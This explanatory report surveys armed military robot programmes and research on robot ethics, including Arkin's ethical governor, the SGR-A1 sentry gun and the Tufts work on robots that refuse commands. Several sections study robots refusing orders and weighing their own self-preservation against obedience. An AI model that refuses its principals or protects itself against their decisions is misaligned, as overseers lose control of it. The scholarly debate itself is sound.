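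England had persuaded Foster-Miller to design MAARS around the lessons of SWORDS. The plan was to give troops the robot, train them and then assign them a mission, so that the Army could learn how to use it. England, one of the officers responsible for the requirements, told AFCEA that there was a place in the Army for a small armed robot, "but right now we don't know what that is". Singer, by contrast, describes a military that "explicitly wants" killing robots. England also warned that a single serious mistake, such as killing a civilian, could set the research back a decade.

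Future Combat Systems, a far more ambitious programme, included two armed robotic vehicles. One was large, and the other was a lighter vehicle with a machine gun and anti-tank missiles, built on the chassis of a robotic load carrier called MULE. The vehicles were to do much of their own navigation, but soldiers were to control the weapons over the network. By common estimates the whole programme cost close to $20 billion, only part of which went to the robots. The Army shelved the large armed vehicle in 2007 and cancelled the lighter one in 2011.

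Weight, as well as safety, could be an obstacle for these machines. England refused to include the MULE load carrier in a 2009 trial because it had become too heavy. A Chinook helicopter could lift the robot, but not together with the platoon it was supposed to support.

### How the Army reworded its ATLAS notice

In early 2019 the U.S. Army invited companies to submit ideas for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), which would use machine learning to find targets for the gun of a ground combat vehicle. The notice asked for technology that would let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than the existing manual process. In February the news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines.

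The Army then added to the notice that all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions would remain subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change policy. It also said it would evaluate every use of AI in the programme against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards. It kept the call for a threefold increase in speed.

The new passage created no obligation, since the directive already applied to the Army. It did clarify the original notice, in which "engage" could mean that the software would fire. Project officials explained that the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a switch to complete the firing circuit. ATLAS was therefore closer to a gunner's aid than to a robot. Because it had a crew on board, it also raised no questions about what a machine should do if it lost its communications link or whether it should protect itself.

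The speed requirement is the more lasting concern. If software presents targets three times as fast, a gunner who keeps up has roughly a third of the time to decide on each one. A physical switch ensures that a person fires, but that person may not have had time to check the target.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), the Army's next attempt at a large armed robot, was to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Army's 2019 plan described three versions, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) reports how well each was supposed to survive.

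| Version | Weight | Weapons | Expected survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Up to 10 tons | Limited, such as anti-tank missiles | Expendable: loss in combat is expected and acceptable |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | Able to defeat light to medium armour | Durable: more survivable than the light version |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | Able to defeat all known enemy armoured vehicles | Non-expendable: as survivable as a crewed vehicle |

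Singer's claim about self-preservation fits the light version well. But the Army wanted the heavy version to be as survivable as a crewed vehicle, even though it would carry no one, probably because a large, heavily armed machine is expensive to replace. The Army did not keep this ranking by survivability. In 2023 it decided to concentrate on the light version, and by 2024 it had merged the family into a single vehicle with a common chassis.

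The Army planned for operators in nearby crewed vehicles to control the RCV. It hoped that one operator could eventually control several, or that the vehicles could operate more autonomously. The Congressional Research Service account does not include a requirement for what an RCV must do if it loses contact with its operator. Until January 2023, the directive had a rule against selecting new targets after losing contact, which would have covered an RCV with semi-autonomous weapons.

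The driving software caused more trouble. After a test of off-road autonomy in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Army's own software package had also had problems, and its leaders conceded that the first robots would be useful only for limited kinds of mission.

By March 2025 the Army had reportedly chosen Textron's Ripsaw 3 as the winner. On 1 May the general in charge of ground combat vehicles told staff by email that "RCV will stop development", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. An Army source said the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to depend on one supplier and "pay almost $3 million per copy".

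Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reported that two senior defence officials had confirmed the cancellation of the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Army secretary that the decision was "a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Army was looking for a cheaper approach, not giving up on ground robots. Price and immature software seem to have stopped the RCV, and there is no sign that the Army had changed its mind about arming robots.

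Later contracts have been for less contentious jobs. The Army picked AM General, American Rheinmetall and three other companies to develop supply robots, and a separate group including Caterpillar and Overland AI to develop robots that breach obstacles, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. The Marine Corps went further and ordered production vehicles, signing a contract worth nearly $20 million to bring autonomous ground vehicles into its air-defence units, as Williams (2026) reported in June in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*. "Autonomous" describes the vehicle here and does not establish that any weapon on it would select its own targets.

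### South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun

The SGR-A1 is a stationary gun that Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, developed with Korea University and other partners for the border with North Korea. The South Korean government funded the work from 2003. The company presented the gun in 2006 at a reported price of about $200,000, slightly less than a SWORDS robot.

The machine's cameras and infrared sensors detect and track people who approach. When somebody comes within about ten metres, it asks for a password through a loudspeaker and uses voice recognition to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun. It can reportedly also recognise raised arms as surrender and hold its fire.

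None of the American robots had to recognise surrender, because their operators made that judgment. Automating the recognition of surrender is useful but covers only part of what the law requires. As Shay notes, soldiers may not attack a combatant who has surrendered or is wounded, and a badly wounded person may be unable to raise both arms or answer a challenge. The South Korean developers avoided the harder task of telling civilians from soldiers by treating anyone who crossed the line as an enemy, since civilians may not enter that part of the border zone. A lost farmer or a defector would have to depend on the password or the surrender gesture.

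Accounts conflict on whether the gun can fire without a person. Yoo Myung-ho, an engineer at Samsung Techwin, said in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but press coverage at the time also described an automatic mode in which the machine could decide. In 2010, when the South Korean military was trying out the guns, company spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said they could not fire automatically at people they detected. The company may have removed the automatic mode, Huh may have been describing how the military had set up the guns, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

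Whether the gun can fire without a person matters most when the link to the operator fails. If only a person can fire it, cutting the cable stops it from firing, but in an automatic mode it might keep firing with nobody able to stop it. Under the American directive, a gun with that mode would need senior review because it targets people.

### Remote control for firing, autonomy for driving

In the American programmes, soldiers kept control of the weapons while the Army paid for vehicles that could do more of their own driving. Signal delay is part of the reason for automating the driving. Shay gives the example of a robot in Iraq or Afghanistan with an operator in the United States. The video takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator by satellite, and the command to stop takes another quarter of a second to return. At a slow walking pace of three feet per second, the robot has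 moved 18 inches by then and may already have hit a bomb around the corner. The same delay matters much less for a Predator drone, which flies far from any obstacle.

Moving the operator closer to the robot shortens the delay but puts a soldier in danger. In a city, concrete and steel weaken the signal so much that the operator may have to stay within a few dozen yards. A robot that can stop itself before hitting a wall needs fewer instructions. Each remotely controlled robot also occupied a soldier full time, so the Army could not save on personnel by buying more of them. Solving these communication and staffing problems does not require the robot to choose whom to shoot.

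Under a U.S. Army contract, American Rheinmetall's vehicles are to carry supplies to and from the front line by themselves, and soldiers will direct them with spoken commands, according to Harbinger's *American Rheinmetall Awarded U.S. Army Contract for Project Sustainment* (2026), a supplier's press release. Harbinger promises that each soldier will be able to direct more robots and that the vehicles will need minimal human intervention.

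Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense in 2023 that, under the Pentagon's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for use against equipment. Armed ground robots have since fought in Ukraine, giving the American military an example to study. If one soldier has to direct several armed vehicles, requests to approve shots will compete for that soldier's attention, which will increase the pressure to automate firing as well.

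## The US Army's research on an ethical governor for lethal robots

While SWORDS robots were deployed in Iraq, the U.S. Army was paying the Mobile Robot Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology to find out whether a robot could apply the law of war without a person deciding when to fire. Ronald Arkin, the lab's director, proposed the work to the Army Research Office in 2006. According to Communications of the ACM, he received $300,000 over three years, about $70,000 more than the price of one SWORDS robot. He spent the first year surveying opinion, the second designing the software and the third building and testing a prototype. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists three graduate students working half-time, one undergraduate and a tenth of his own time.

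The goal was a robot that would kill only within the law and could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do" under stress. This fits only part of Singer's claim. The Army did pay for research on robots that kill in the years just before he wrote, but the research was on how to stop them from killing unlawfully. The project is also weak evidence of what the Army required, because it was a research grant. According to the final report's cover sheet, the findings are not an official Army position, and Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the idea had been "a hard sell".

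### How the governor tests an attack

Arkin set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. He called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's conclusions, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) reposted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

The design is for robots whose control software can already find targets and propose attacks. Arkin placed a checkpoint between that software and the weapons, and called it the ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is an add-on, so engineers could fit it to many kinds of robot or just as easily leave it off.

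A person has to take responsibility before the robot may use lethal force. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype "responsibility adviser" that informs the operator about the mission's rules and records who accepted responsibility for it. The governor permits lethal force only while that person still accepts responsibility, the mission is authorised and the attack is militarily necessary.

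When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether the sensor data on the target meets a minimum level of certainty, which commanders set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot is not allowed to fire, though it could move to get a better view.

The governor then checks the attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it would break any of them. If the target is an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies that person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

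Even when an attack breaks no prohibition, the governor allows it only if at least one mission rule obliges the robot to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. This requirement is stricter than the law of war, which generally permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters whether or not they are obliged to. How much protection it adds depends on how officers write the obligations, since an order to engage every enemy soldier would satisfy it almost every time.

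Finally, the governor looks for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable harm to everything else. If it finds none, or if the attack failed an earlier test, the governor blocks the attack and reports the broken rule to the robot's planning software and the operator.

### The formal version

In Arkin's notation, P is the set of all responses the robot could make, and ρ is one of them. P_lethal, the subset that uses lethal force, is divided into P_l-ethical, the responses that satisfy all the rules, and P_l-unethical, those that don't. The governor is meant to keep every response in P_l-unethical from reaching the weapons. The permissible responses are therefore all the non-lethal ones plus P_l-ethical.

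Let λ be the certainty with which the sensors have classified a target, and τ the minimum certainty for the mission. The robot may fire only if all of these hold:

- λ ≥ τ
- every prohibition in the set C_forbidden is false, meaning that the attack breaks none of them
- at least one obligation in the set C_obligate is true
- some combination of weapon and release point keeps collateral damage within the limit for that target

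A lethal response that fails any of these conditions becomes the "null response", which in the prototype means the robot continues its mission without firing.

### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's robot simulator. A simulated drone follows a fixed route over an area with two "kill zones" where it is allowed to attack. The team designed the drone's control software to order an attack on every enemy it identifies, so only the governor can prevent a wrongful attack.

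In one test the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The governor turns the available data into a list of facts: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. It then compares those facts with the prohibitions, one of which reads:

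`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

Both halves are true, so the attack is forbidden. The governor suppresses it without considering obligations or weapons, and the drone flies on.

The law prohibits attacks on cultural property, according to the plain-language description stored with the coded rule, but the rule itself prohibits attacks on anything near cultural property, which protects the soldiers as well as the graves. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and how near a target must be for the rule to apply.

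The rule also depends on a complete map. If nobody had marked the cemetery on the map, the second half of the condition would presumably be false, and the governor would find no violation. The certainty threshold wouldn't catch this error, because it concerns the identity of the target.

### A convoy and a taxi

In another test, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the mission's rules oblige the drone to attack convoys, so the governor has to choose a weapon.

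The team invented the weapon data. They gave the drone's 500-pound bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and assumed it could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. For its Hellfire missile, the figures were 20% and 20 feet. They also rated the military necessity of each target from 1, which justifies no collateral damage, to 5, which can justify a high amount. The convoy was at level 2, which allows a low amount.

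The governor starts with the most effective weapon, in this case the bomb. It rejects every release point that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and picks the least harmful of the others. A bomb released there could still kill the people in the taxi, but that is within the limit for level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but the governor never evaluates that option, because its algorithm moves to a less effective weapon only when the best release point for the current one is unacceptable. The prototype therefore minimises harm for one weapon at a time, not across all the weapons on board. There is a military case for this, since a missile with a one-in-five chance of success would probably leave the convoy intact. But with this rule, the programmers judged before the drone took off how much risk to civilians a convoy is worth.

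The simulations show that software can apply rules when it is given the correct facts. The simulated drone did not have to recognise soldiers through a real camera. The tests also included no human soldiers facing the same choices, so they can't show whether the robot would have behaved more humanely than a person.

### Guilt as a limit on weapons

The governor's estimate of casualties can be wrong, so the project also produced a prototype ethical adaptor, which restricts the robot after an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. Arkin and his student Patrick Ulam based the adaptor on a psychological model of guilt. Unexpected civilian deaths raise a number that represents guilt. When it passes a threshold, the software disables the more destructive weapons, and at the maximum it disables all of them. The number cannot fall during a mission, so the restrictions cannot be loosened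 until people have reviewed what happened.

The name "guilt" overstates what this number does. It makes the robot stop using a weapon that has done too much harm, which is useful, but does not correct whatever made the estimate wrong. Arkin's final report presents the adaptor as a proof of concept.

The 2007 design also recommended building ethical limits into the control software so that it would rarely propose an unlawful attack. The final report's list of prototypes includes the governor, the adviser and the adaptor, but not these built-in limits. They might have been the most valuable of the four components, because a governor that checks finished proposals can only refuse them or change the weapon and the aim.

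### When an operator can overrule the governor

Communications of the ACM describes two kinds of operator override. In a negative override, the operator stops an attack that the governor has permitted. This raises little ethical difficulty, because holding fire breaks none of the prohibitions. In a positive override, the operator makes the robot fire after the governor has refused permission.

With a positive override, an operator could use the robot to commit the crimes it is supposed to prevent. Under the scheme that Arkin and colleagues describe, a person who overrides a rule takes responsibility for doing so. The governor tells the operator which rule the attack would break and gives a plain-language explanation of it. If a commander wanted to attack the funeral anyway, the software would identify the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks, and the commander could no longer claim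 not to have known about it.

Such a record deters people only if somebody reads it and is willing to prosecute. It also does not help the people at the funeral. Permanent changes to the rules are harder to make, because altering the coded law of war in the robot's long-term memory takes "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement, however, can change with every mission.

Arkin's robot can object to an order and give a reason, but it carries out the order if the commander insists. The design goes further than Directive 3000.09, though it still leaves the final decision to a human. If jamming cut the link to the operator, the operator could not override the governor, either to permit an attack or to stop one, and the governor would be the only remaining check on the weapons.

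### Why Arkin did not want a self-preservation drive

Arkin considers robots' indifference to their own existence a moral advantage, whereas Singer mentions it as something armies want for convenience. A soldier who sees someone holding an object may have a second to decide whether it is a rifle or a shovel. Waiting could be fatal, so the soldier has a strong reason to shoot. A robot can wait, move closer, or let the other person fire first, because the worst result for its own side is a wrecked machine. Arkin concludes that armed robots don't need self-preservation as a leading drive, if they need it at all, and that commanders can sacrifice them when appropriate.

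A commander can set the governor's certainty threshold high to reduce the chance that the robot shoots a civilian, accepting that it will sometimes hesitate and be destroyed.

Arkin gives other reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. They can carry better sensors and combine information faster, they do not get angry or seek revenge, and they could report crimes by the soldiers around them. He also cites a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Of all these reasons, the one about self-preservation requires the least advanced technology, since a robot does not need to be intelligent to hold fire.

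It also depends on the robot being cheap enough to lose. A commander with only a few heavy Robotic Combat Vehicles would have reason to set the threshold lower. Arkin's own biography lists robot survivability among his research interests, so he did not ignore the machine's survival altogether.

The other condition is that nobody's life depends on the robot firing. If it is guarding a platoon, waiting for certainty puts the soldiers behind it at risk. The commander who sets its threshold for firing would then face the same pressure that makes a frightened soldier shoot. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for a robot that scouts alone and weaker for one that protects people. Drone crews also run no personal risk and still kill civilians by mistake, so fear is only one cause of these errors.

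### What people thought in 2007

Arkin and Lilia Moshkina, one of his graduate students, ran the survey online and closed it in October 2007. They sought responses from four groups: robotics researchers, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Arkin's final report gives percentages but not the number of respondents. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a higher education and a positive attitude to robots. Only 11% of respondents were women. The results therefore do not represent public opinion in any country.

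Even in this robot-friendly sample, 56% of respondents said it was unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. They preferred human soldiers to remotely controlled robots, and remotely controlled robots to autonomous ones. The second gap was larger than the first, which suggests they cared more about who makes the decision than about whether a machine carries it out. Reconnaissance was the most acceptable job for a robot and crowd control the least.

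Most respondents (72%) thought that ethical standards such as the law of war apply to robots, and 66% wanted robots to meet higher standards than soldiers. Military respondents and policymakers were more likely than the others to favour the same standard for both. That difference could matter because these two groups are closer to the people who write requirements.

On obedience, 59% of respondents believed that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, though Americans were less willing than others to grant this right. Arkin takes the overall result to mean that ethical behaviour may matter more to people than human control. His own design is more cautious, since the positive override lets a person overrule the robot's refusal. The summary does not report any question about whether robots should protect themselves.

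Respondents saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of military robots and the risk to civilians as the main concern. But 69% thought that robots would make it easier to start wars, which an ethical governor cannot prevent because it checks only individual attacks. Respondents held soldiers most responsible for errors and robots least, yet 40% still considered an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent, a view that few legal systems could act on.

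### Telling combatants from civilians

The best-known objections come from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Sharkey and Arkin published opposing articles in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010. In *Legal & Ethical Precepts of Emerging Military Technology*, Lucas (2013) cites the pair as the two sides of the debate.

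Sharkey's first objection is that a governor's decisions can only be as good as the information it receives. A robot may detect a person and even a weapon, but whether someone is a combatant is not visible in the way that height is. The law largely defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to encode. In a war against insurgents without uniforms, a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd or a wedding guest, so soldiers judge people by their behaviour and apparent intentions.

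Arkin's team conceded in advance that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of the research, and said only that they believed it would eventually be possible. Arkin also replies that the robots should be compared with soldiers, who make terrible mistakes, not with perfection. He proposed using them alongside soldiers and only in narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, where fewer civilians are likely to be present.

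Cameras and image-recognition software have improved greatly since 2010, so Sharkey's point about sensors has lost some of its force. His point about the definition is as strong as before, because a better camera can show a rifle more clearly but can't show what its owner is about to do. The certainty threshold doesn't solve this either, since a system can be highly certain and still wrong.

### Proportionality as a judgement

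The law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least damage, which software can help with, from the hard problem of deciding whether the attack is worth any civilian deaths at all. He argues that no common unit exists for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. Asaro similarly argues that proportionality depends on context and on subjective estimates of value, and that applying the law requires a human to interpret it.

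Arkin is more optimistic about how much interpretation is needed. He told Weng in an interview for the website Robohub that the logic behind his system "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That seems right for a rule against bombing hospitals, but it is much less convincing for proportionality.

The convoy test supports Sharkey's distinction. The search for a release point solves the easy problem reasonably well. For the hard problem, the software uses a necessity score set in advance to look up a limit in a table. People made the judgement, as Sharkey and Asaro would want, but before anyone knew about the taxi. If the convoy turned out to be retreating, or the taxi full of children, the score would stay at 2 until somebody changed it. A human operator could reconsider, if there is one with a working link and enough time.

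### Responsibility for the robot's mistakes

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Sparrow objects to lethal autonomous robots on the grounds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for wrongful deaths. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers for actions they couldn't predict, or the commander for actions nobody could control, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly take the blame.

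The responsibility adviser seems to answer Sparrow's objection directly, because it identifies a person who accepted responsibility before the mission. Sparrow could reply that agreeing to take the blame does not make it fair, since a commander who accepts responsibility for a machine without understanding how it might fail is in much the same position as one who never accepted it.

Sparrow's argument is stronger when the machine is less predictable. He had in mind robots that learn and act on reasons of their own, whereas Arkin's governor follows written rules that a commander can read. If the robot bombs a cemetery because nobody marked it on the map, investigators could find out who prepared the map. Responsibility is harder to assign for errors of perception, especially when the robot uses software that has learned from examples to recognise soldiers, because no one may be able to explain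 why it mistook a particular shepherd for a fighter. Even then, a military could hold commanders liable for using a weapon they knew to be unreliable, so the problem seems serious but may be solvable.

In a 2012 article, Asaro argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Arkin argues that if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths. Simulations and field tests could not settle their disagreement, because it is about what makes a killing in war acceptable. Evidence could show whether Arkin's robots would save lives, but his project did not produce that evidence.

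### Arkin's later position

From 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until research could show whether they would protect civilians better than soldiers do, but he opposed a permanent ban as premature. In 2019 he, Paul Scharre and several AI researchers who favoured a ban, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, proposed a renewable five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. The proposal allowed some exceptions but would be stricter than the American directive.

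Arkin's laboratory also extended the research beyond the battlefield. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue that robots in eldercare and childcare need moral standards too, and Arkin told Weng that he believed the same architecture could regulate service robots. Later work on military robots dealt with choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to take a lawful shot when honour or the support of the local population counts against it. The 2007 design could hardly represent such a choice, because once an obligation applied and no prohibition did, only the limit on collateral damage could keep the robot from firing.

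Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin had received little feedback from the Defense Department and it was unclear when, if ever, the department would use his system. The Navy and DARPA later funded other research on robots that judge or refuse orders, but neither version of Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to have an ethical governor.

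## Navy and DARPA research on robots that judge or refuse orders

The US Navy also funded work on robot ethics during Arkin's Army project. In December 2008, Lin and colleagues at California Polytechnic State University delivered a report on autonomous military robots to the Office of Naval Research. They set out to identify the risks of these machines early, and built no software. They noticed that the word "ethics" did not appear in the Pentagon's plan for uncrewed systems up to 2032. They wanted to guide the research and prevent a public backlash, and they saw no need for a moratorium.

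### What the Navy report makes of Asimov's laws

Asimov's laws have problems even outside war. A robot can harm people without knowing it, for example by serving somebody a glass of contaminated water. If the First Law covers only harm the robot knows about, a criminal could split a job among several machines, with one placing the dynamite, another attaching the cord and a third lighting it. The First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so a robot might spend all its time preventing small risks. Removing that clause would be worse, because a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence, see a bystander walk into the line of fire, and have no duty to stop.

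Lin and colleagues argue that Asimov's laws are "simply inapplicable to the military context" because military robots will probably have orders to use lethal force against people, which the First Law forbids. Their argument supports part of Singer's claim, and it appears in a report that the Navy paid for and received before he published his piece.

They propose combining some fixed rules with machine learning, rather than reversing the laws, to give the robot something like the character of a good soldier, fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart. Because nobody could build that in 2008, they suggest programming the robot to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement in the meantime, but warn that this is much harder than it sounds.

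### Whether a robot may refuse an order

Lin and colleagues assume that a military robot will have what they call a "slave morality", meaning that its commander sets its goals and it can choose only how to reach them. They use this to answer Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for an autonomous robot's crimes. Such a robot is a tool, they argue, and commanders are responsible for the tools they choose, unless a programmer or manufacturer caused a fault the commander did not know about. A soldier who was "only following orders" is still to blame because the soldier, unlike a correctly programmed robot, could have disobeyed.

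In their view, machine learning doesn't change this, as long as the robot learns only better ways to reach its goals and cannot overwrite the goals themselves. Those goals include following the law of war and the rules of engagement. This answer has the same weakness as Arkin's responsibility adviser, because a commander may not understand what the robot has learned.

The report later describes a robot that refuses an order. A commander orders it to attack a house known to shelter insurgents, but its sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. The robot refuses because its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties.

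The rules of engagement are also orders. If they outrank the order to attack, a robot that refuses to attack because of them is still obeying its own side. Its refusal therefore does not contradict the idea of a robot that cannot disobey. The same is true of a weapon that breaks off an attack at its time limit under Directive 3000.09.

Lin and colleagues do not decide whether the robot or the officer should prevail, or who is responsible for the consequences, such as the insurgents later killing somebody. They also worry that letting robots refuse orders might expand the circumstances in which human soldiers may refuse them.

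A kill switch would let the army shut down a malfunctioning robot, but an enemy who learned how to use it could shut the robot down too.

### Testing, self-defence and the report's recommendations

The report sets a fairly low ethical standard by requiring robots to behave at least as well as human soldiers. Under this standard, using robots would be wrong if they posed a greater risk to civilians than soldiers do. The report recommends that the military test them thoroughly and introduce them gradually to find out whether they do.

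Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing has limits. The software may contain millions of lines of code, and no test range reproduces a battlefield. They cite a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14. They concede that it may not be clear how dangerous a robot is until it causes its first deaths.

They are less sure than Arkin that a robot should do without self-preservation. A military robot might cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, and they ask whether something that expensive shouldn't be able to defend itself. An enemy may also find it easier to capture a robot intact than a tank or an aircraft, which usually suffers heavy damage first, and could then hack or copy the robot. But a robot that defends itself is more likely to shoot a civilian by mistake. They suggest a compromise may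 be necessary but don't say what it would be.

The conclusions nevertheless list several ways to make early robots safer, including leaving out self-defence. The military could also allow robots to target only weapons or other machines, give them only non-lethal weapons until they prove reliable, or confine lethal ones to a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled. These are ideas for further study, and the Navy did not have to adopt any of them.

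### The Navy's 2014 grant for moral competence

In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research announced a much larger project. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?*, the office granted $7.5 million over five years to Tufts, Brown, Yale and Georgetown universities and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Naval Technology reports the same sum. Paul Bello, who directed the Navy's cognitive science programme, said that uncrewed systems were still "dumb" compared with people but were becoming more automated at a faster pace, and that researchers were trying to catch up.

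The project studied "moral competence". Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown and one of the project's leaders, said in an interview with Brown University (2014) that a morally competent robot would know its community's norms and let them guide its behaviour. It would also recognise when others break those norms, and have the vocabulary to justify its actions or apologise for them.

Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer imagined this working at two levels. The first is a checklist of clear rules, such as helping a wounded soldier. The second is what he called "deeper moral reasoning", which the robot would need to handle a conflict its programmers had not foreseen. For example, it might come across a wounded soldier while delivering ammunition that other soldiers urgently need, and stopping to help could lead to deaths elsewhere.

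Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* sets out a similar research plan. A fast first layer of software would flag situations that raise an ethical issue. The next would combine deduction with analogies, and slower layers would use more elaborate logic. The robot would also have to explain its reasoning to people in English. Malle warned against trying to build all this as a single "moral module", whereas Arkin's governor is a separate check on the robot's weapons.

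The grant is weak evidence about lethal robots because none of Malle's examples involves a weapon. They were a rescue robot choosing between two people calling from under earthquake rubble, a medical robot whose patient begs for more morphine when no doctor is reachable, and a car whose drunk owner needs to drive a child to hospital. The grant is better evidence about obedience, since at least two of the examples concern a machine deciding whether to do what a person wants. The Navy was willing to fund research on that question, though not necessarily to buy a robot that ever refuses an order.

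### Five conditions for accepting a command

The project's most concrete work on refusal came from Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts. Scheutz was the grant's principal investigator. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
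3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it now, given its other tasks.
4. Role and obligation: the robot's relationship to the speaker obliges it to comply.
5. Permissibility: doing it would break no ethical or social norm.

The order to attack the house shows how these conditions could work together. The robot first checks that it has a plan for attacking a building, and then that its weapon works and the house is within range. It isn't busy with something more urgent, such as covering a retreat. The speaker is its commander, so the order has authority. But attacking a house full of children would break the rules of engagement, so the order fails the fifth condition and the robot refuses it.

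The robot also has to give its reason. This could help with the dilemma that Lin and colleagues left open, because the officer may not know about the children. If the robot replied only that it could not comply, the officer might think it was broken and send an aircraft to bomb the house. Reporting what it has detected lets the officer reconsider.

In the software, Briggs and Scheutz combine the fourth and fifth conditions in one rule:

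`obl(α, φ) AND NOT per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)`

Here α is the robot and φ is what someone wants it to do. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. Its obligations depend on who is speaking. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but certain commands work only when an administrator gives them. An engineer can therefore check whose orders the robot follows.

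The demonstration used only one ethical principle: an action that might harm any person or robot is unsafe, and the robot is allowed not to do it. Under the rule above, the robot refuses whenever it has that permission.

Under this principle, an armed robot would refuse to attack the house even if only insurgents were inside, because any attack might harm somebody. A military version would need exceptions for lawful attacks, and writing those exceptions is the hard part, as Arkin's critics argued. The five conditions provide a place for such rules in the robot's software but do not include the rules themselves.

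### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz tested the software on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it replied that it could not do that because there was no support. The person repeated the order, and the robot said that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated this promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked when ordered a third time.

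The robot put self-preservation ahead of obedience until the person gave it a reason to trust the order. One of Asimov's robots would have walked off the edge at the first command, and Singer's military buyer would presumably want the same. This small demonstration used an easy case to show how refusal works, and it does not show what the Navy would require of a robot in combat.

The robot had no way to check that the person would catch it. A commander could exploit the same weakness at the house by claiming that the children had left. A robot with working sensors could compare the claim with what it detects, but designers would have to decide which it should trust. If it always trusted its sensors, it would be harder to deceive but also harder to correct when the sensors are wrong.

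Briggs and Scheutz present the work as a proof of concept. They had hand-coded the part that looks up reasons for a refusal, and had not yet tested the system systematically. In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues call it critical that robots be able to reject commands that violate norms and could harm people.

### How people respond to robots that protest

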